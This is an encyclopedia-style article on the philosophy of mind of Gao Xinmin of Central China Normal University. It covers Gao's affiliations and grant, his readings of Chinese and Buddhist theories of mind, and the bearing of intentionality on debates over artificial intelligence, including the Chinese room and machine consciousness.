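# Gao Xinmin: career and work in the philosophy of mind

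## Education, university posts, students and research grants

Gao Xinmin (高新民) is a philosopher of mind at Central China Normal University (华中师范大学) in Wuhan, China. Gao publishes in Chinese, mainly on intentionality, the self, and Chinese and Buddhist theories of the mind, and has also written on how artificial intelligence differs from human intelligence. A different Gao Xinmin works on internet policy in China and also comments on AI.

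### What the philosophy of mind studies

The philosophy of mind is the study of what minds are and how they relate to bodies and the physical world. *心灵哲学* ("Philosophy of Mind"), Yang Jianguo's description of a course at Central South University, includes some typical questions. Is the mind an immaterial thing, is it the brain, or is it related to the brain as a program is to a computer's hardware? How can creatures like us have thoughts about things? Can science explain consciousness?

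The three answers to the first question have different consequences. If the mind is immaterial, it would need some way of moving a material body. If the mind is the brain, it could not exist without a brain. If the mind is more like a program, other hardware might run it, and whether a machine could have a mind becomes a serious question.

Much of Gao's work deals with intentionality, the power of a mental state, word or picture to be about something. Beliefs, fears and memories all have it, not just intentions to act. It is puzzling because a person can think about a bridge that nobody ever built. Ordinary physical relations, such as standing next to something or colliding with it, need two things that exist, but thinking about something apparently does not. Philosophers also separate original from derived intentionality. The printed word "bridge" has derived intentionality because it is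 about bridges only through the way readers and writers use it. A thought about a bridge seems to be about the bridge without anyone using it that way, and philosophers who accept this appearance call the thought's intentionality original.

Philosophers use the word "qualia" for the felt qualities of experiences such as tasting coffee, feeling an ache or seeing red. In *佛教心灵哲学重构之我见* ("A View on Reconstructing the Buddhist Philosophy of Mind"), Gao and Hu Shuizhou (2018) treat qualia as a recent discovery of Western philosophers, who still argue over them fiercely.

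To naturalise the mind is to explain mental phenomena in terms that natural science accepts. Gao (2016), in *中国心灵哲学的“心理多主论”* ("The 'Theory of Many Mental Masters' in Chinese Philosophy of Mind"), describes this as using scientific concepts, theories and principles to explain concepts that are not basic. For example, a first attempt to naturalise intentionality, or aboutness, might be to claim that a brain state is about smoke because smoke regularly causes it. But fog sometimes causes the same state, so the explanation must also show why the person has mistaken fog for smoke, rather than correctly registered "smoke or fog". A large part of the difficulty is accounting for error without tacitly assuming aboutness at the start.

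According to Gao and Hu, the philosophy of mind has a different task from psychology and cognitive science, which is to establish what kind of existence mental phenomena have and, on that basis, what their essence is. This requires an inventory of mental phenomena, because the more kinds philosophers know, the safer their generalisations about all of them will be. To compile the inventory, philosophers need a criterion, a feature that every mental phenomenon has and nothing else does.

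Gao and Hu describe two extreme criteria for what counts as mental. Under the narrow criterion, only human beings have mental phenomena, and only states with intentionality qualify. Opponents call this human chauvinism. Under the wide criterion, anything that can take in and process information has a mind. Gao and Hu reject this outright as an unprincipled loosening of standards, objecting that a mousetrap would then have a mind.

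*西方心灵哲学的最新发展、瓶颈问题与国际学术攻关中的中国担当* (Gao, 2024) discusses recent developments and bottlenecks in Western philosophy of mind and what Chinese philosophers might contribute. Gao again wants researchers to survey individual cases as fully as they can, leaving out no typical kind, before they generalize. This partly explains the range of Gao's subjects, because a philosopher who starts with such a survey has good reason to look at what other traditions claim to have found in the mind, as well as the cases that English-language philosophers usually discuss.

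### Posts and co-authors, 2005 to 2024

The dates of Gao's career come from journal bylines and author notes. These do not cover Gao's education, appointment and promotion dates, the theses Gao supervised, or any office in a learned society.

Gao was at Central China Normal University by October 2005, when *从意向性看人工智能的发展方向* ("The Direction of Artificial Intelligence Seen from Intentionality") appeared in the journal *Science, Technology and Dialectics*. The paper, by Mao Huabin and Gao (2005), discusses what theories of intentionality could offer to AI research and lists the School of Politics and Law (政法学院) as the address for both.

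Gao and Chu Zhaohua (储昭华) edited an anthology, *心灵哲学* ("Philosophy of Mind"), which the Commercial Press in Beijing published in 2008. In the notes to the 2016 paper, Gao cites an essay from it by J. Jaynes on four hypotheses about the origin of the mind, on pages 458 to 476.

Gao's listed affiliation for 2014 is doubtful. An online index gives a single address, the university's School of Foreign Languages (外国语学院), for both Zhang Yu and Gao on their 2014 paper *意向性本体论地位问题的折中解答* ("A Compromise Answer to the Question of Intentionality's Ontological Status"). Most likely, the address belongs to Zhang, the first author, and the indexer attached it to both names. No other paper places Gao in that school. The index entry also contains at least one clear error, giving the grant number 12&ZD120 as "128LZD120", apparently because the ampersand was misread. The entry is therefore weak evidence that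 Gao ever held a post in foreign languages.

Gao's affiliations are better documented from the end of 2015. The university's own journal received Gao's paper on the many mental masters on December 25, 2015, and published it in March 2016. The Chinese byline gives Gao's address as the Centre for Mind and Cognition (心灵与认知研究中心), and the English one gives the School of Marxism. Gao could have belonged to both. Chinese universities commonly have a School of Marxism, which teaches the compulsory courses in political theory and often employs philosophers, and its members can also belong to a research centre. It is not clear from the bylines whether Gao moved to the School of Marxism from the School of Politics and Law or the university reorganized its schools.

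Gao and Zhang Yu collaborated again the following year on *佛教心灵哲学的“发现”与探索* ("The 'Discoveries' and Explorations of Buddhist Philosophy of Mind", 2017), which interprets the *Shurangama Sutra*, a Buddhist scripture. Their collaboration lasted at least three years and moved from Western debates about intentionality to Buddhist texts.

By May 2018 Gao was a professor at the Centre, according to the author note to Gao's paper with Hu Shuizhou (胡水周) in *Academic Monthly* (学术月刊). Hu was then a doctoral student at the same Centre. Gao may well have supervised Hu, since a professor and a doctoral student who publish together from one centre are quite often supervisor and student, but the note does not name a supervisor.

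Gao held the same rank and post in April 2019, when *Academic Monthly* published *“同一性危机”与叙事自我论* ("The 'Identity Crisis' and the Narrative Theory of the Self") by Gao and Lu Rui (卢锐). Lu was then a 助教 (assistant) at the Centre, the lowest of the four teaching ranks at Chinese universities. Lu was thus a junior colleague, and it would take separate evidence to show that Lu had earlier been Gao's student. Mao Huabin and Zhang Yu also share a byline with Gao, but there is no evidence about whether Gao supervised them.

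In these notes, *Academic Monthly* printed the Centre's Chinese name both with and without the character 与 ("and"), and used both forms in one 2019 note, so a search under a single form will miss some of the papers. The notes show that the Centre had a professor, a doctoral student and a junior teacher between 2018 and 2019. They give Gao no title there beyond professor, so it is unclear from them whether Gao directed the Centre.

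In 2024 Gao published a sole-authored article in *Yuejiang Academic Journal* (阅江学刊), a periodical of Nanjing University of Information Science and Technology. The article again lists Gao's affiliation as Central China Normal University, so the dated records of Gao's affiliation there span nineteen years.

### The major project

The only research grant listed on Gao's papers is a major project of China's National Social Science Fund, the state fund for research in the humanities and social sciences. The Fund awards these large grants by competitive tender to a team under a chief investigator, hence the full Chinese label 重大招标项目, "major tendered project". Each grant supports the team's work over several years, and team members credit it in the resulting papers.

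Gao's project, "Eastern and Western Philosophy of Mind and Their Comparison" (东西方心灵哲学及其比较研究), had the number 12&ZD120. The first two digits of such numbers ordinarily give the year of the award, which here would be 2012. Gao acknowledged the grant in the 2014 paper with Zhang, in 2016, and in 2018, when Gao and Hu described their paper as one of the project's interim results (阶段性成果). Chinese researchers use that phrase for work they publish before a project's final product. The project was probably still open when Gao and Hu submitted their paper, although the delay between writing and printing makes the phrase a rough guide to dates.

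The three papers also give some idea of what the comparison covered. The 2014 paper is about a dispute in contemporary philosophy of mind over whether intentionality really exists. The 2016 paper is about Chinese accounts of what governs mental life, and the 2018 paper is about Buddhist ones. So the grant supported work on Western questions as well as on the Eastern traditions Gao wanted to compare with them.

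Gao's position in the team is harder to determine. Gao is an author of all three papers and the sole author of the longest, which is consistent with being either the chief investigator or a productive member of the team. The acknowledgements give only the project's title and number. Wang Shipeng also wrote under the project's name, publishing a piece in the university's journal with the grant's full title, *国家社会科学基金重大项目 东西方心灵哲学及其比较研究* (2016).

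## Books on Western philosophy of mind and the comparison with Chinese and Buddhist thought

Gao's 2008 anthology with Chu Zhaohua presented foreign writing on the mind in Chinese translation. It included an essay by Julian Jaynes, an American psychologist who used ancient texts to study how consciousness began. The essay mattered to Gao because of its bearing on China. Jaynes and the scholar M. Carr had studied words such as 心 (heart or mind) and 知 (to know) in the *Book of Songs*, the oldest collection of Chinese poetry, and developed a theory of how the Chinese language for describing the mind evolved.

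Gao found it more surprising that Indian scholars were also studying the subject. One, K. R. Rao, had argued that Chinese thinkers look inward at the mind, as Indian thinkers do, but also explain it through *qi*, the breath or vital stuff that they believed everything is made of. Chinese scholars had also published a great deal, but Gao thought they had concentrated on moral cultivation and paid too little attention to topics they could debate with Western philosophers, such as intentionality, personal identity and the role of the body in thought. Gao's 2016 paper was meant to start filling that gap.

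### The theory of many mental masters

Gao holds that Chinese philosophers generally believed several agents run a person's mental life, each with its own origin, make-up and duties, whereas Descartes believed a single thinking substance does. Gao calls the Chinese view the theory of many mental masters (心理多主论). He compares the mind in the *Yellow Emperor's Inner Classic*, an ancient medical work, to a loose country of many small states, where the heart has at most slightly more power than the others, although some Chinese texts call the heart the ruler.

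The places of the main agents come mostly from the medical tradition, and the duties of the two souls come from the twelfth-century Confucian Zhu Xi.

| Agent | Usual place | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Heart-mind (心) | Heart, or sometimes the head | Thinks, directs the body, judges right and wrong |
| *Hun* soul (魂) | Liver | Plans, chooses and controls action |
| *Po* soul (魄) | Lungs | Sees, hears and remembers |
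| Essence (精) | Kidneys | Sustains life, sharpens the senses and thought |
| Breath (气) | Moves through the body | Forms body and mind, makes perception possible |
| Spirit (神) | Heart | Perceives and, at its best, understands everything clearly |

Gao treats "heart-mind" as the most overused word in Chinese philosophy and sorts its uses before discussing the heart-mind itself. The word can mean the organ in the chest, a place in the brain, the ruler of the body, the power of thought, or the moral mind that sages and ordinary people share. Zhu Xi had already separated three senses: the heart that perceives, the heart that governs, and the heart that contains moral principle. Gao compares this to modern analytic philosophy, where philosophers often begin with how people use a word.

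Zhu Xi also cited the deafness and forgetfulness of old people as evidence that the two souls do different work. He attributed both to a weakening *po*. Some Daoists counted three *hun* and seven *po* in each person.

Essence, breath (*qi*) and spirit are harder to classify. *Qi* is usually a physical term, but in one Daoist text all perception of colour and sound depends on it. Essence can mean semen or a subtle power that gives clear sight when it reaches the eyes and clear thought when it gathers in the heart. Gao denies that Chinese thinkers made spirit an independent substance, although it is the term that most resembles the Western soul. He reads it as a higher-order phenomenon that appears when essence, *qi* and the body are in the right condition and disappears when they fail.

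### Zichan's account of the souls

Gao's most fully worked-out example of naturalisation in Chinese thought comes from the *Zuozhuan*, an early chronicle. It records a speech about the *hun* and *po* by Zichan, a statesman of the sixth century BCE.

Gao first describes the popular belief that a person has souls as well as a body. These souls are fine and vapour-like, and after death they may become ghosts that help or harm the living. Zichan keeps the souls but explains their origin differently. In his account, the *po* appears when a human life first takes form, and the *hun* is its *yang* side, *yin* and *yang* being the two complementary aspects of *qi*. The souls therefore begin with the body rather than entering it from elsewhere. They are the finest workings of the body's material, and they can know things as well as keep a person alive.

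According to the same theory, only strong souls survive death as ghosts, so many people leave none. Gao adopts the historian Qian Mu's explanation that a ghost in Zichan's sense is momentum that has not yet run out. Kong Yingda, a seventh-century commentator, attributed a newborn's cry and limb movements to the *po* and identified the *hun* with the understanding that a child gradually gains.

This resembles naturalisation, since Zichan explains the souls with a theory that Chinese thinkers also used for weather and illness. The resemblance is only partial, though, because in the *Zuozhuan* Zichan is asked whether a murdered nobleman named Boyou could have become a ghost, and he says yes.

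*Qi* itself is a bigger problem, because a naturalistic explanation should not start from anything mental. Gao says *qi* has both a mental and a physical sense and can bridge the two, which makes the explanation much easier but much less informative. Gao seems aware of this, and puts quotation marks around "scientific concepts" when applying the phrase to *qi* and essence. Zichan's speech is better evidence of an early wish to explain souls through a general theory of nature than of a forerunner to today's causal theories of intentionality.

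### Wang Fuzhi and the unity of the mind

Gao finds four answers in the Chinese texts to the question of how a person with many masters could act as one. In the *Yellow Emperor's Inner Classic*, the masters are largely independent. Other writers merge some of them. Wang Chong, for example, identified the *hun* with refined *qi* in the first century. The seventeenth-century philosopher Wang Fuzhi kept the masters distinct but put one above the rest. Wang Yangming, the leading Confucian of the early sixteenth century, held that "nature", "heart", "Heaven" and similar words are names for a single reality seen from different sides.

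Wang Yangming's view fits badly under Gao's heading, because if the names all refer to one thing, there is only one master with many names. The theory of many mental masters therefore describes one strong tendency in Chinese thought, which some of the most influential Confucians opposed.

Gao praises Wang Fuzhi most. In Wang's scheme, the liver houses the *hun*, the lungs the *po*, the spleen intention, the kidneys will and the heart spirit. All five organs have some intelligence of their own, but philosophers single out the heart because the other four work through spirit. The *hun*, for example, is spirit's envoy, and the *po* waits for spirit before moving. Gao thinks this solved the problem of unity. Wang does name a coordinator, though he says little about how the coordination works.

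Gao also reads Wang Fuzhi as a theorist of the embodied mind, someone who thinks that the mind depends on the whole body and not just the brain. Wang says that without eyes the heart cannot tell colours apart, and without hands and feet it cannot get anything done. This is weak support, since almost anyone could agree, including a dualist who treats the eyes as instruments of an immaterial soul. Gao's case depends on Wang's stronger claim that the heart's intelligence is itself spread through the five organs and suffers damage when any one of them fails.

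### China's claimed lead, and two difficulties

Gao divides the philosophy of mind into two kinds. In truth-seeking philosophy of mind (求真性), philosophers study whether the mind exists in its own right, what it consists of and what it does. In value-oriented philosophy of mind (价值性), they assume that the mind has undeveloped resources and study how people can use them to become wiser, better and especially happier. For example, a philosopher doing the first kind might ask what anger is, while one doing the second might ask how a person can stop being ruled by it.

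According to Gao, Western philosophers traditionally did only the first and have begun to notice the second in recent decades. Chinese philosophers did both but leaned towards the second. Gao also claims that China was ahead of the West in the philosophy of mind until the nineteenth century, and that its lead lay mainly in value-oriented work.

The examples at the end of the paper do not match that claim very well, because they are all truth-seeking achievements. Gao credits Chinese philosophers with avoiding a sharp split between mind and body, doing without a mental substance, recognising embodiment, seeing the mind as constantly changing, and naturalising it. Some of the claims that Chinese philosophers held these views first are also doubtful. Epicurus explained the soul in terms of atoms around 300 BCE, and Hume argued in 1739 that introspection finds a stream of perceptions and no self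 that has them. Western philosophy was never entirely dualist, so using Descartes as the main Western example makes Chinese thought look more unusual than it was.

Gao concedes two difficulties with the doctrine of the souls. Critics may complain of an "ontological population explosion", in which every mental function gets its own entity. The doctrine also contains traces of animism. In one Daoist text, a pine tree has its own *hun* and *po*, and in another, a person's souls fuse with those of all other things, as one piece of metal melts into another.

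Gao partially answers the first complaint by saying that Chinese philosophers mostly treated mental items as properties, states or events, and seldom as substances. The *hun* might then be no more a separate thing added to the body than a wave is a separate thing added to the water. But it is not clear that a property can be a master. If the *hun* governs, chooses and has a territory, it sounds like an agent, and there are as many such agents as the critics say. If it is only a way the body works, their number no longer matters, but neither does much of the talk about masters. Gao's paper does not settle which it is.

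### Do the modern categories fit the old texts?

Gao's comparison depends on reading old Chinese terms as terms about the mind. Shen Shunfu, a philosopher at Shandong University, criticizes this practice in *心脏与心灵* ("The Heart and the Mind", 2026). Shen points out that the old character 心 is a picture of the heart, the organ that the Confucians thought did the knowing. Shen argues that later readers were wrong to interpret this organ as a mind, because the mind of modern Western philosophy is a spirit separate from the body.

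This is a stronger objection to Gao's translation than to Gao's interpretation. If 心 always meant a bodily organ, Wang Fuzhi's view that thought depends on the body is closer to the tradition's ordinary assumption and less of a discovery. Shen's "mind", however, is the mind as Descartes described it. Many Western philosophers now think the mind is physical, and 心 is much more comparable to their conception of it. Gao also separates the organ from the thinking subject and discusses only the subject, although the texts often don't distinguish between them.

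In *儒学“心性”概念的哲学本质及其当代转化* ("The Philosophical Essence of the Confucian Concept of 'Heart-Nature' and Its Contemporary Transformation"), Huang Yushun (2023) argues that the theory of the heart and human nature, which some scholars present as the common core of Chinese philosophy, was a construction of the Song and Ming dynasties, roughly the tenth to the seventeenth century. According to Huang, neither Confucius nor Mencius held it. The same caution applies to Gao, who moves quickly between Zichan, Daoist manuals and Ming Confucians and often attributes the result to "Chinese philosophy of mind".

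Gao does not read every Western topic into Chinese philosophy. Chinese philosophers did not usually place an idea or representation between a word and the thing it names, so Gao concludes that they had no debate about mental representation or about propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that it will rain.

### Buddhist philosophy of mind

Gao makes even larger claims in his papers on Buddhism. In 2017 he and Zhang used the *Shurangama Sutra* to argue that Buddhist philosophy of mind has the advantage over contemporary Western philosophy of mind. They credited it with three discoveries: a "true mind" hidden in ordinary mental life, deep layers of mind, and mental phenomena that exist only as they appear to someone.

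In their 2018 paper, Gao and Hu Shuizhou set these discoveries in a more systematic account. They think Western scholars go wrong in two ways. Deflationists start from the framework of analytic philosophy and find very little philosophy of mind in Buddhism, while liberals count every Buddhist remark about the mind as philosophy of mind. Gao and Hu want to apply an accepted framework strictly while keeping what is distinctive in Buddhism.

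Their test for the mental is luminosity (明性), meaning that beings know when they are in a mental state and can examine how it unfolds if they wish. In ordinary life this takes a second mental act, as when a person is annoyed and then notices the annoyance. The true mind supposedly needs no second act, because its awareness does not separate what knows from what is known.

Some of the supposed discoveries seem to fail this test. The Yogacara school of Buddhism placed two further kinds of consciousness beneath the ordinary senses and thought. The storehouse consciousness (阿赖耶识) keeps the traces of past actions as "seeds" that later produce new experiences. *Manas* (末那识) constantly watches the storehouse, even in sleep, and mistakes it for a self. But Gao and Hu say that ordinary people have this mental state without knowing that it is occurring. They could reply that advanced meditators can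 detect it, but *manas* would then pass only a weaker test, that someone could come to know of the state.

The theory gives Gao and Hu an interesting argument about the self. Nearly everyone has a sense of being one lasting owner of their experiences, but having an idea of something does not prove that it exists, and they give the idea of God as an example. *Manas* explains where the idea of the self comes from. The storehouse is continuous but changes at every moment, so it is more like a river than a lasting owner. On this account, the self is an illusion that *manas* produces. The explanation depends on the evidence for *manas*, however, and a person could accept the argument about ideas but explain the illusion differently, for example by how memory works.

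Their account centres on the doctrine of "one mind, two gates" (一心二门) from *The Awakening of Faith in the Mahayana*. It holds that the true mind and the changing, deluded mind are two aspects of the same mind, as muddy water and clear water are the same water. But Gao and Hu also describe the true mind as present throughout reality and as the source of all things, which is hard to fit into a strict framework for the philosophy of mind. A deflationist would call this cosmology or religious doctrine, and could fairly accuse Gao and Hu of the liberalism they criticise.

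They defend the discoveries by comparing them with qualia, arguing that Western philosophers who take qualia seriously should also take seriously what Buddhist meditators have found. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because anyone who has tasted coffee can check whether it tastes like something, whereas by their account only very advanced practitioners encounter the subtler states. The reports may still be true, but outsiders would need a way to tell a discovery from an experience that the training produced.

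Their discussion of mental afflictions, such as craving and conceit, is more persuasive. Buddhists want to remove these states, which is a value-oriented aim. To find out whether this is possible, they have to ask what the states depend on. They conclude that a mental state arises only when a sense organ, an object and consciousness come together, so it will not arise if one is missing. This is the clearest case in Gao's work of the two kinds of philosophy of mind helping each other, because a practical aim leads to a truth-seeking theory.

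### Personal identity and the narrative self

In 2016 Gao set the self aside as too complicated and promised to treat it separately. The 2019 paper with Lu Rui takes up one part of the topic, which is what makes someone the same person over time when body and character both change. Defenders of the narrative theory say that people become lasting selves by telling stories about their lives that connect their past actions to their present ones and to what they intend to do later.

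Gao and Lu regard this as an original theory and trace it to the boom in research on narrative in the later twentieth century. Their own explanation is more basic, that a person remains the same because the person's life, mental and bodily together, goes on. They add that identity always includes difference, so change in a person does not prove that the person has been replaced.

The difference matters when someone loses all memory in an accident. That person can no longer tell the old story, so a strict narrative theorist may have to say that the earlier self is gone. If identity depends on the continuation of a life, the same person still exists. This view is also consistent with the 2018 river image, because a life can continue without an unchanging self.

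Gao and Lu hold that what makes a person alive is the unchanged continuation of living. This is close to circular, because saying that the same life continues already uses the idea of sameness that needed explaining. They would need an independent account of when a later stretch of life belongs to the same life as an earlier one.

Researchers at Gao's centre continued to study the self. In *自我研究的“现象学转向”与自我悖论新解* ("The 'Phenomenological Turn' in Research on the Self and a New Solution to the Paradox of the Self"), Wang Shipeng (2020), then an associate professor there, asks why experience seems to require a self that nobody finds in experience. Wang wants philosophers to examine people's sense of self before asking whether the self exists, the order that Gao and Hu had praised in Buddhism. According to Wang's author note, the centre is part of the School of Marxism, which probably explains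 why Gao's 2016 paper lists two addresses.

### The 2024 proposals

By 2024 Gao was more concerned with what Chinese philosophers should do next than with what they had achieved. Gao argued that it was not enough for Chinese scholars to follow and review foreign work. Gao blamed the problem of quality in the field as a whole partly on a "conceptual vacuum", meaning that philosophers lack suitable words for what mental phenomena are, and called for a "conceptual revolution" that would supply a new system of categories.

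The 2016 paper's example of what is missing is "flood-like *qi*" (浩然之气), Chinese writers' term for a moral energy that a person builds up through right action. Gao says that it is neither simply mental nor simply physical, or perhaps both. A philosopher with only those two categories must force it into one of them or leave it out.

Gao wants researchers to complete the survey of mental phenomena that the earlier papers began before they build new categories. This is sensible because a theory built only on beliefs and pains may not fit moods or meditative states. But researchers cannot complete the survey without some theory. As Gao and Hu had said, an inventory needs a criterion for what counts as mental, and any such criterion is already a general claim about the mind. A researcher who adopts luminosity as the criterion will list the true mind but have trouble with unconscious beliefs, while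 one who adopts intentionality may include unconscious beliefs but have trouble with the true mind. Researchers would therefore have to revise the survey and the theory in light of each other.

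## From the study of intentionality to questions about artificial intelligence

Gao was writing about artificial intelligence by 2005, when Gao and Mao Huabin discussed what theories of intentionality could offer AI research. This was more than a decade before Gao's papers on the many mental masters and the Buddhist mind. The link between intentionality and AI comes from a problem about minds in general that philosophers were discussing before anyone had built an electronic computer.

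### Why intentionality is hard to explain

The philosopher Franz Brentano started the modern discussion of intentionality in 1874. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* divides his view into three claims. Mental states point to things other than themselves. Those things have "intentional inexistence", which may mean that they exist inside the mind, that they need not exist at all, or both. All mental states, and only mental states, have intentionality. The last claim is awkward for anyone who thinks the mind is physical, because if nothing physical can be about anything, thoughts cannot be brain states.

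Thoughts about real things raise a puzzle, though a less famous one than thoughts about things that do not exist. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ava believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a socialist. The belief is a state inside Ava, who may never have seen Jospin, yet it would be a different belief if it were about somebody else. The puzzle is how a state inside one person can depend for its identity on another person far away.

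How people think of a thing also matters. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are two names for Venus, and Ava can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is, if she doesn't know that they are the same planet. By contrast, anyone who kicked Jospin in 2001 kicked the French prime minister, whether or not they knew who he was. A physical explanation of intentionality therefore has to explain how a person thinks of a thing as well as which thing they are thinking of.

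### The 2014 paper on a compromise

Zhang and Gao asked whether intentionality really exists and in what sense. They described two established answers, the eliminativist view that it does not exist and the realist view that it does. They thought later work in the philosophy of mind had gradually exposed defects in both.

The usual objections to eliminativism and realism show why a third answer is attractive. Friends who know that Li wants to catch a train and believes it leaves at nine can predict that Li will be at the station just before nine. Eliminativists have to explain why such predictions succeed so often if there are no beliefs. They also have trouble stating their own view, because a theory that denies aboutness still seems to be about something. Realists avoid these problems, but they have to explain how Ava's belief about Jospin can exist in a physical world.

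Zhang and Gao saw more promise in a newer compromise, which combines the plausible parts of the older theories with new ideas. Supporters of its several versions all reinterpret basic terms such as "substance" and "existence" before deciding whether intentionality exists.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett held a well-known position of roughly this type, comparing beliefs to centres of gravity. A lorry's centre of gravity helps engineers predict whether the lorry will tip over, but a mechanic could not find it by taking the lorry apart. Beliefs might exist in a similar sense, as part of a pattern in what people do, without being separate objects in the head.

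According to Zhang and Gao, the new theories offer a fresh answer to a problem about the mind and a different approach to the question of what exists. They acknowledged that the work was unfinished. One serious danger is that the compromise is only verbal. A realist and an eliminativist could agree to say that beliefs "exist" in some special sense, but still disagree about whether beliefs ever cause people to act. A good version of the theory would have to settle that question too.

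Gao used this approach again in 2016 to answer the complaint about too many souls. The reply was that Chinese philosophers seldom treated mental items as substances, which depends on distinguishing different ways of existing. In 2024 Gao was still calling for more ontological research of this kind, as part of the proposed "conceptual revolution".

### From brains to machines

Suppose the realists are right that some brain states are about things. Then at least one kind of physical system, the brain, has intentionality, which raises the question of what produces it. If the answer is the brain's organisation, a machine with the same organisation would also have intentionality. If the answer is the chemistry of living tissue, a silicon computer would lack it however well the computer performed. If the answer is causal connections between the brain and its surroundings, a machine might need cameras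 and limbs as well as a program.

The other positions in the 2014 paper have different consequences for machines. An eliminativist would say that neither people nor machines have beliefs. On a compromise like Dennett's, a machine would have beliefs if attributing beliefs to it explained its behaviour as well as doing so explains a person's. None of this commits Zhang and Gao to a view about machines, but it shows why a philosopher of intentionality would have reason to write about them.

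Much of the debate about machines uses the distinction between original and derived intentionality. The American philosopher John Searle based an account of language on this distinction. Ronald McIntyre (麦金太尔) explains in *Searle On Intentionality* that, for Searle, what people say gets its intentionality from their mental states, which have it intrinsically. Searle therefore thought that the philosophy of mind is the foundation of the philosophy of language. If he was right, a machine's skilful use of language does not by itself prove that the machine has any intentionality of its own.

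For example, someone in Wuhan might type 明天有雨 into a translation program, which prints "It will rain tomorrow." The English sentence is about the weather, as both the writer and an English reader would understand it. But the program may only have turned one string of characters into another, using patterns in texts that people wrote earlier. In that case the output has derived intentionality, which comes from the people who wrote those texts and the people who use the program.

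Mistakes make the difference clearer. If the program prints "It will snow tomorrow", its users can call this an error because they know what the Chinese sentence means. It is much less clear that the program is wrong by a standard of its own. But a person who looks out of the window and mistakes mist for rain is wrong even if nobody else finds out.

Connecting the program to a rain gauge would help a little, because some of its internal states would then vary with the actual rain. But the gauge's own states already do that, and few people think a rain gauge has thoughts. So the connection may be necessary for original intentionality, but it is hard to believe it is enough.

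### The Chinese room

Searle's best-known argument about computers, published in 1980, is the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a large rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person matches the characters by shape and follows the rules to pass other characters back. The rules are so good that the replies look like those of a native speaker, but the person understands neither the questions nor the answers.

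Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. It manipulates symbols according to their form, and form alone does not determine what they mean, so running the right program cannot be enough for understanding. He aimed the argument at Alan Turing's test, which judges a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a human's. The room would pass this test even though no one inside it knew what the conversation was about.

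Many critics reply that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book, might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the book, do all the work mentally and still not understand Chinese. His critics can still insist that the memorised system understands something the person does not, though this is hard to imagine.

A Nanjing University paper on the argument, *意向性与人工智能* ("Intentionality and Artificial Intelligence"), raises the further objection that Searle traced intentionality to the biology of the brain but never identified what produces it or how. This is a good objection to any claim that only brains can have intentionality, because without knowing what brain tissue contributes, nobody can rule out that some other material could contribute the same thing. It does not refute Searle's narrower conclusion that a program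 alone is not enough for intentionality.

### Gao on AI and the criteria for a mind

Searle asked whether running a program could ever be sufficient for a mind. In 2005, Mao and Gao asked a more practical question about the direction of AI research. Their paper appeared seventeen years before ChatGPT, so it is not a judgement on language models.

In their 2018 paper on Buddhism, Gao and Hu reject the wide criterion for the mental, which implies that a computer running a translation program, for example, does not have a mind just because it processes information. But they regard the human-only criterion as extreme too, so their discussion does not exclude every machine in advance.

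Their own criterion, luminosity, would require a machine to know that it was, say, thinking about rain. Printing the sentence "I am thinking about rain" would not be enough, since a tape recorder can play the same words. An investigator would need evidence that the sentence came from awareness of an actual state, and luminosity provides no method for finding it. This does not show whether Gao thinks a machine could be conscious.

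### Intentionality as a bottleneck for AI

Other Chinese philosophers have treated the absence of intentionality as an obstacle for engineers. In *智能多样性与机器人“无心有智”论* ("Intelligence Diversity and the Theory That Robots 'Have No Mind but Intelligence'"), published in the journal of Gao's university, Yang Zuyi and Xiang Lujuan (2021) argue that robots can be intelligent without having minds. People who model intelligence on the human mind will look for intentionality in robots and not find it. But evolution and swarms also solve problems, and Yang and Xiang think these are equally good models of intelligence.

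Yang and Xiang nevertheless call the lack of intentionality a bottleneck, and say that explaining intentionality and meaning is urgent for machine translation, text processing and deep conversation between people and machines. The history of language models since then makes this doubtful. Engineers made enormous progress on translation and conversation while philosophers were still arguing about what intentionality is. Either these tasks did not need original intentionality, or engineers produced some of it without a theory. Either way, the philosophical problem remains, but it was not the practical barrier that Yang and Xiang expected.

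Xie Furong and Han Xiaofen, of the University of South China, compare symbolic and connectionist AI in *基于意向性视域下的人工智能符号主义与联结主义探究* ("Exploration of Artificial Intelligence Symbolism and Connectionism from the Perspective of Intentionality"). In symbolic AI, programmers write explicit rules for handling symbols. Xie and Han think these symbols are too abstract to give a machine full human intentionality. Connectionists train networks of simple units loosely modelled on neurons. Xie and Han consider this an improvement, but object that people cannot adequately explain what the networks do. They recommend combining thought and computation with interaction between the machine and its environment.

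Their objection to symbolic AI is close to the Chinese room argument. Their objection to neural networks is weaker, because it concerns what researchers know about a network rather than what the network can do. Nobody can yet explain in detail how a brain produces a thought about rain either, but few people conclude that brains don't produce such thoughts.

### Could a machine be conscious?

Machine consciousness and intentionality are related but separate questions. Many philosophers accept that some beliefs are unconscious, and these are about something even though nobody feels them at the time. A machine might therefore have states that are about the weather without having any experiences.

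Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun (2023), philosophers at Xiamen University, argue in *从单智慧体社会到多智慧体社会* ("From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society") that AI could be conscious in principle. They rely on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. They compare this to defining a mousetrap as anything that turns free mice into caught mice, whatever its materials or mechanism. Pain, on this view, is whatever state is caused by bodily injury and, together with other mental states, leads to the appropriate behaviour. Human and dog nervous systems can both have such a state, and Wang and Ma conclude that a suitably programmed computer could too.

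Critics often say that this leaves out qualia, since a state could play the role of pain without hurting. Wang and Ma reply that people with different brains can share feelings with each other and even with animals, which would be hard to explain if only one physical structure could produce a given feeling. This is some evidence that feelings can occur in different brains, but much weaker evidence that they can occur in computers, because people and dogs share ancestry and have similar nervous systems.

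Wang and Ma also give two replies to the Chinese room argument. They first use the information theory of the American philosopher Fred Dretske, on which a device carries the information that something is the case if it would not otherwise be in its present state. They think this shows that scientists could naturalise intentionality and then encode it. They then imagine a robot with a successor to GPT-4 inside it. The robot connects the instructions it hears to objects around it and to its own plans and movements. They say such a robot should count as understanding what it hears.

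The robot is a better candidate for understanding than the person in the room. But Wang and Ma get this result by adding connections to the world, so they have not shown that a program alone is sufficient for understanding. Dretske's definition also faces the problem of error shown in the fog and smoke example, because a state that could not occur without rain could never be a false sign of rain.

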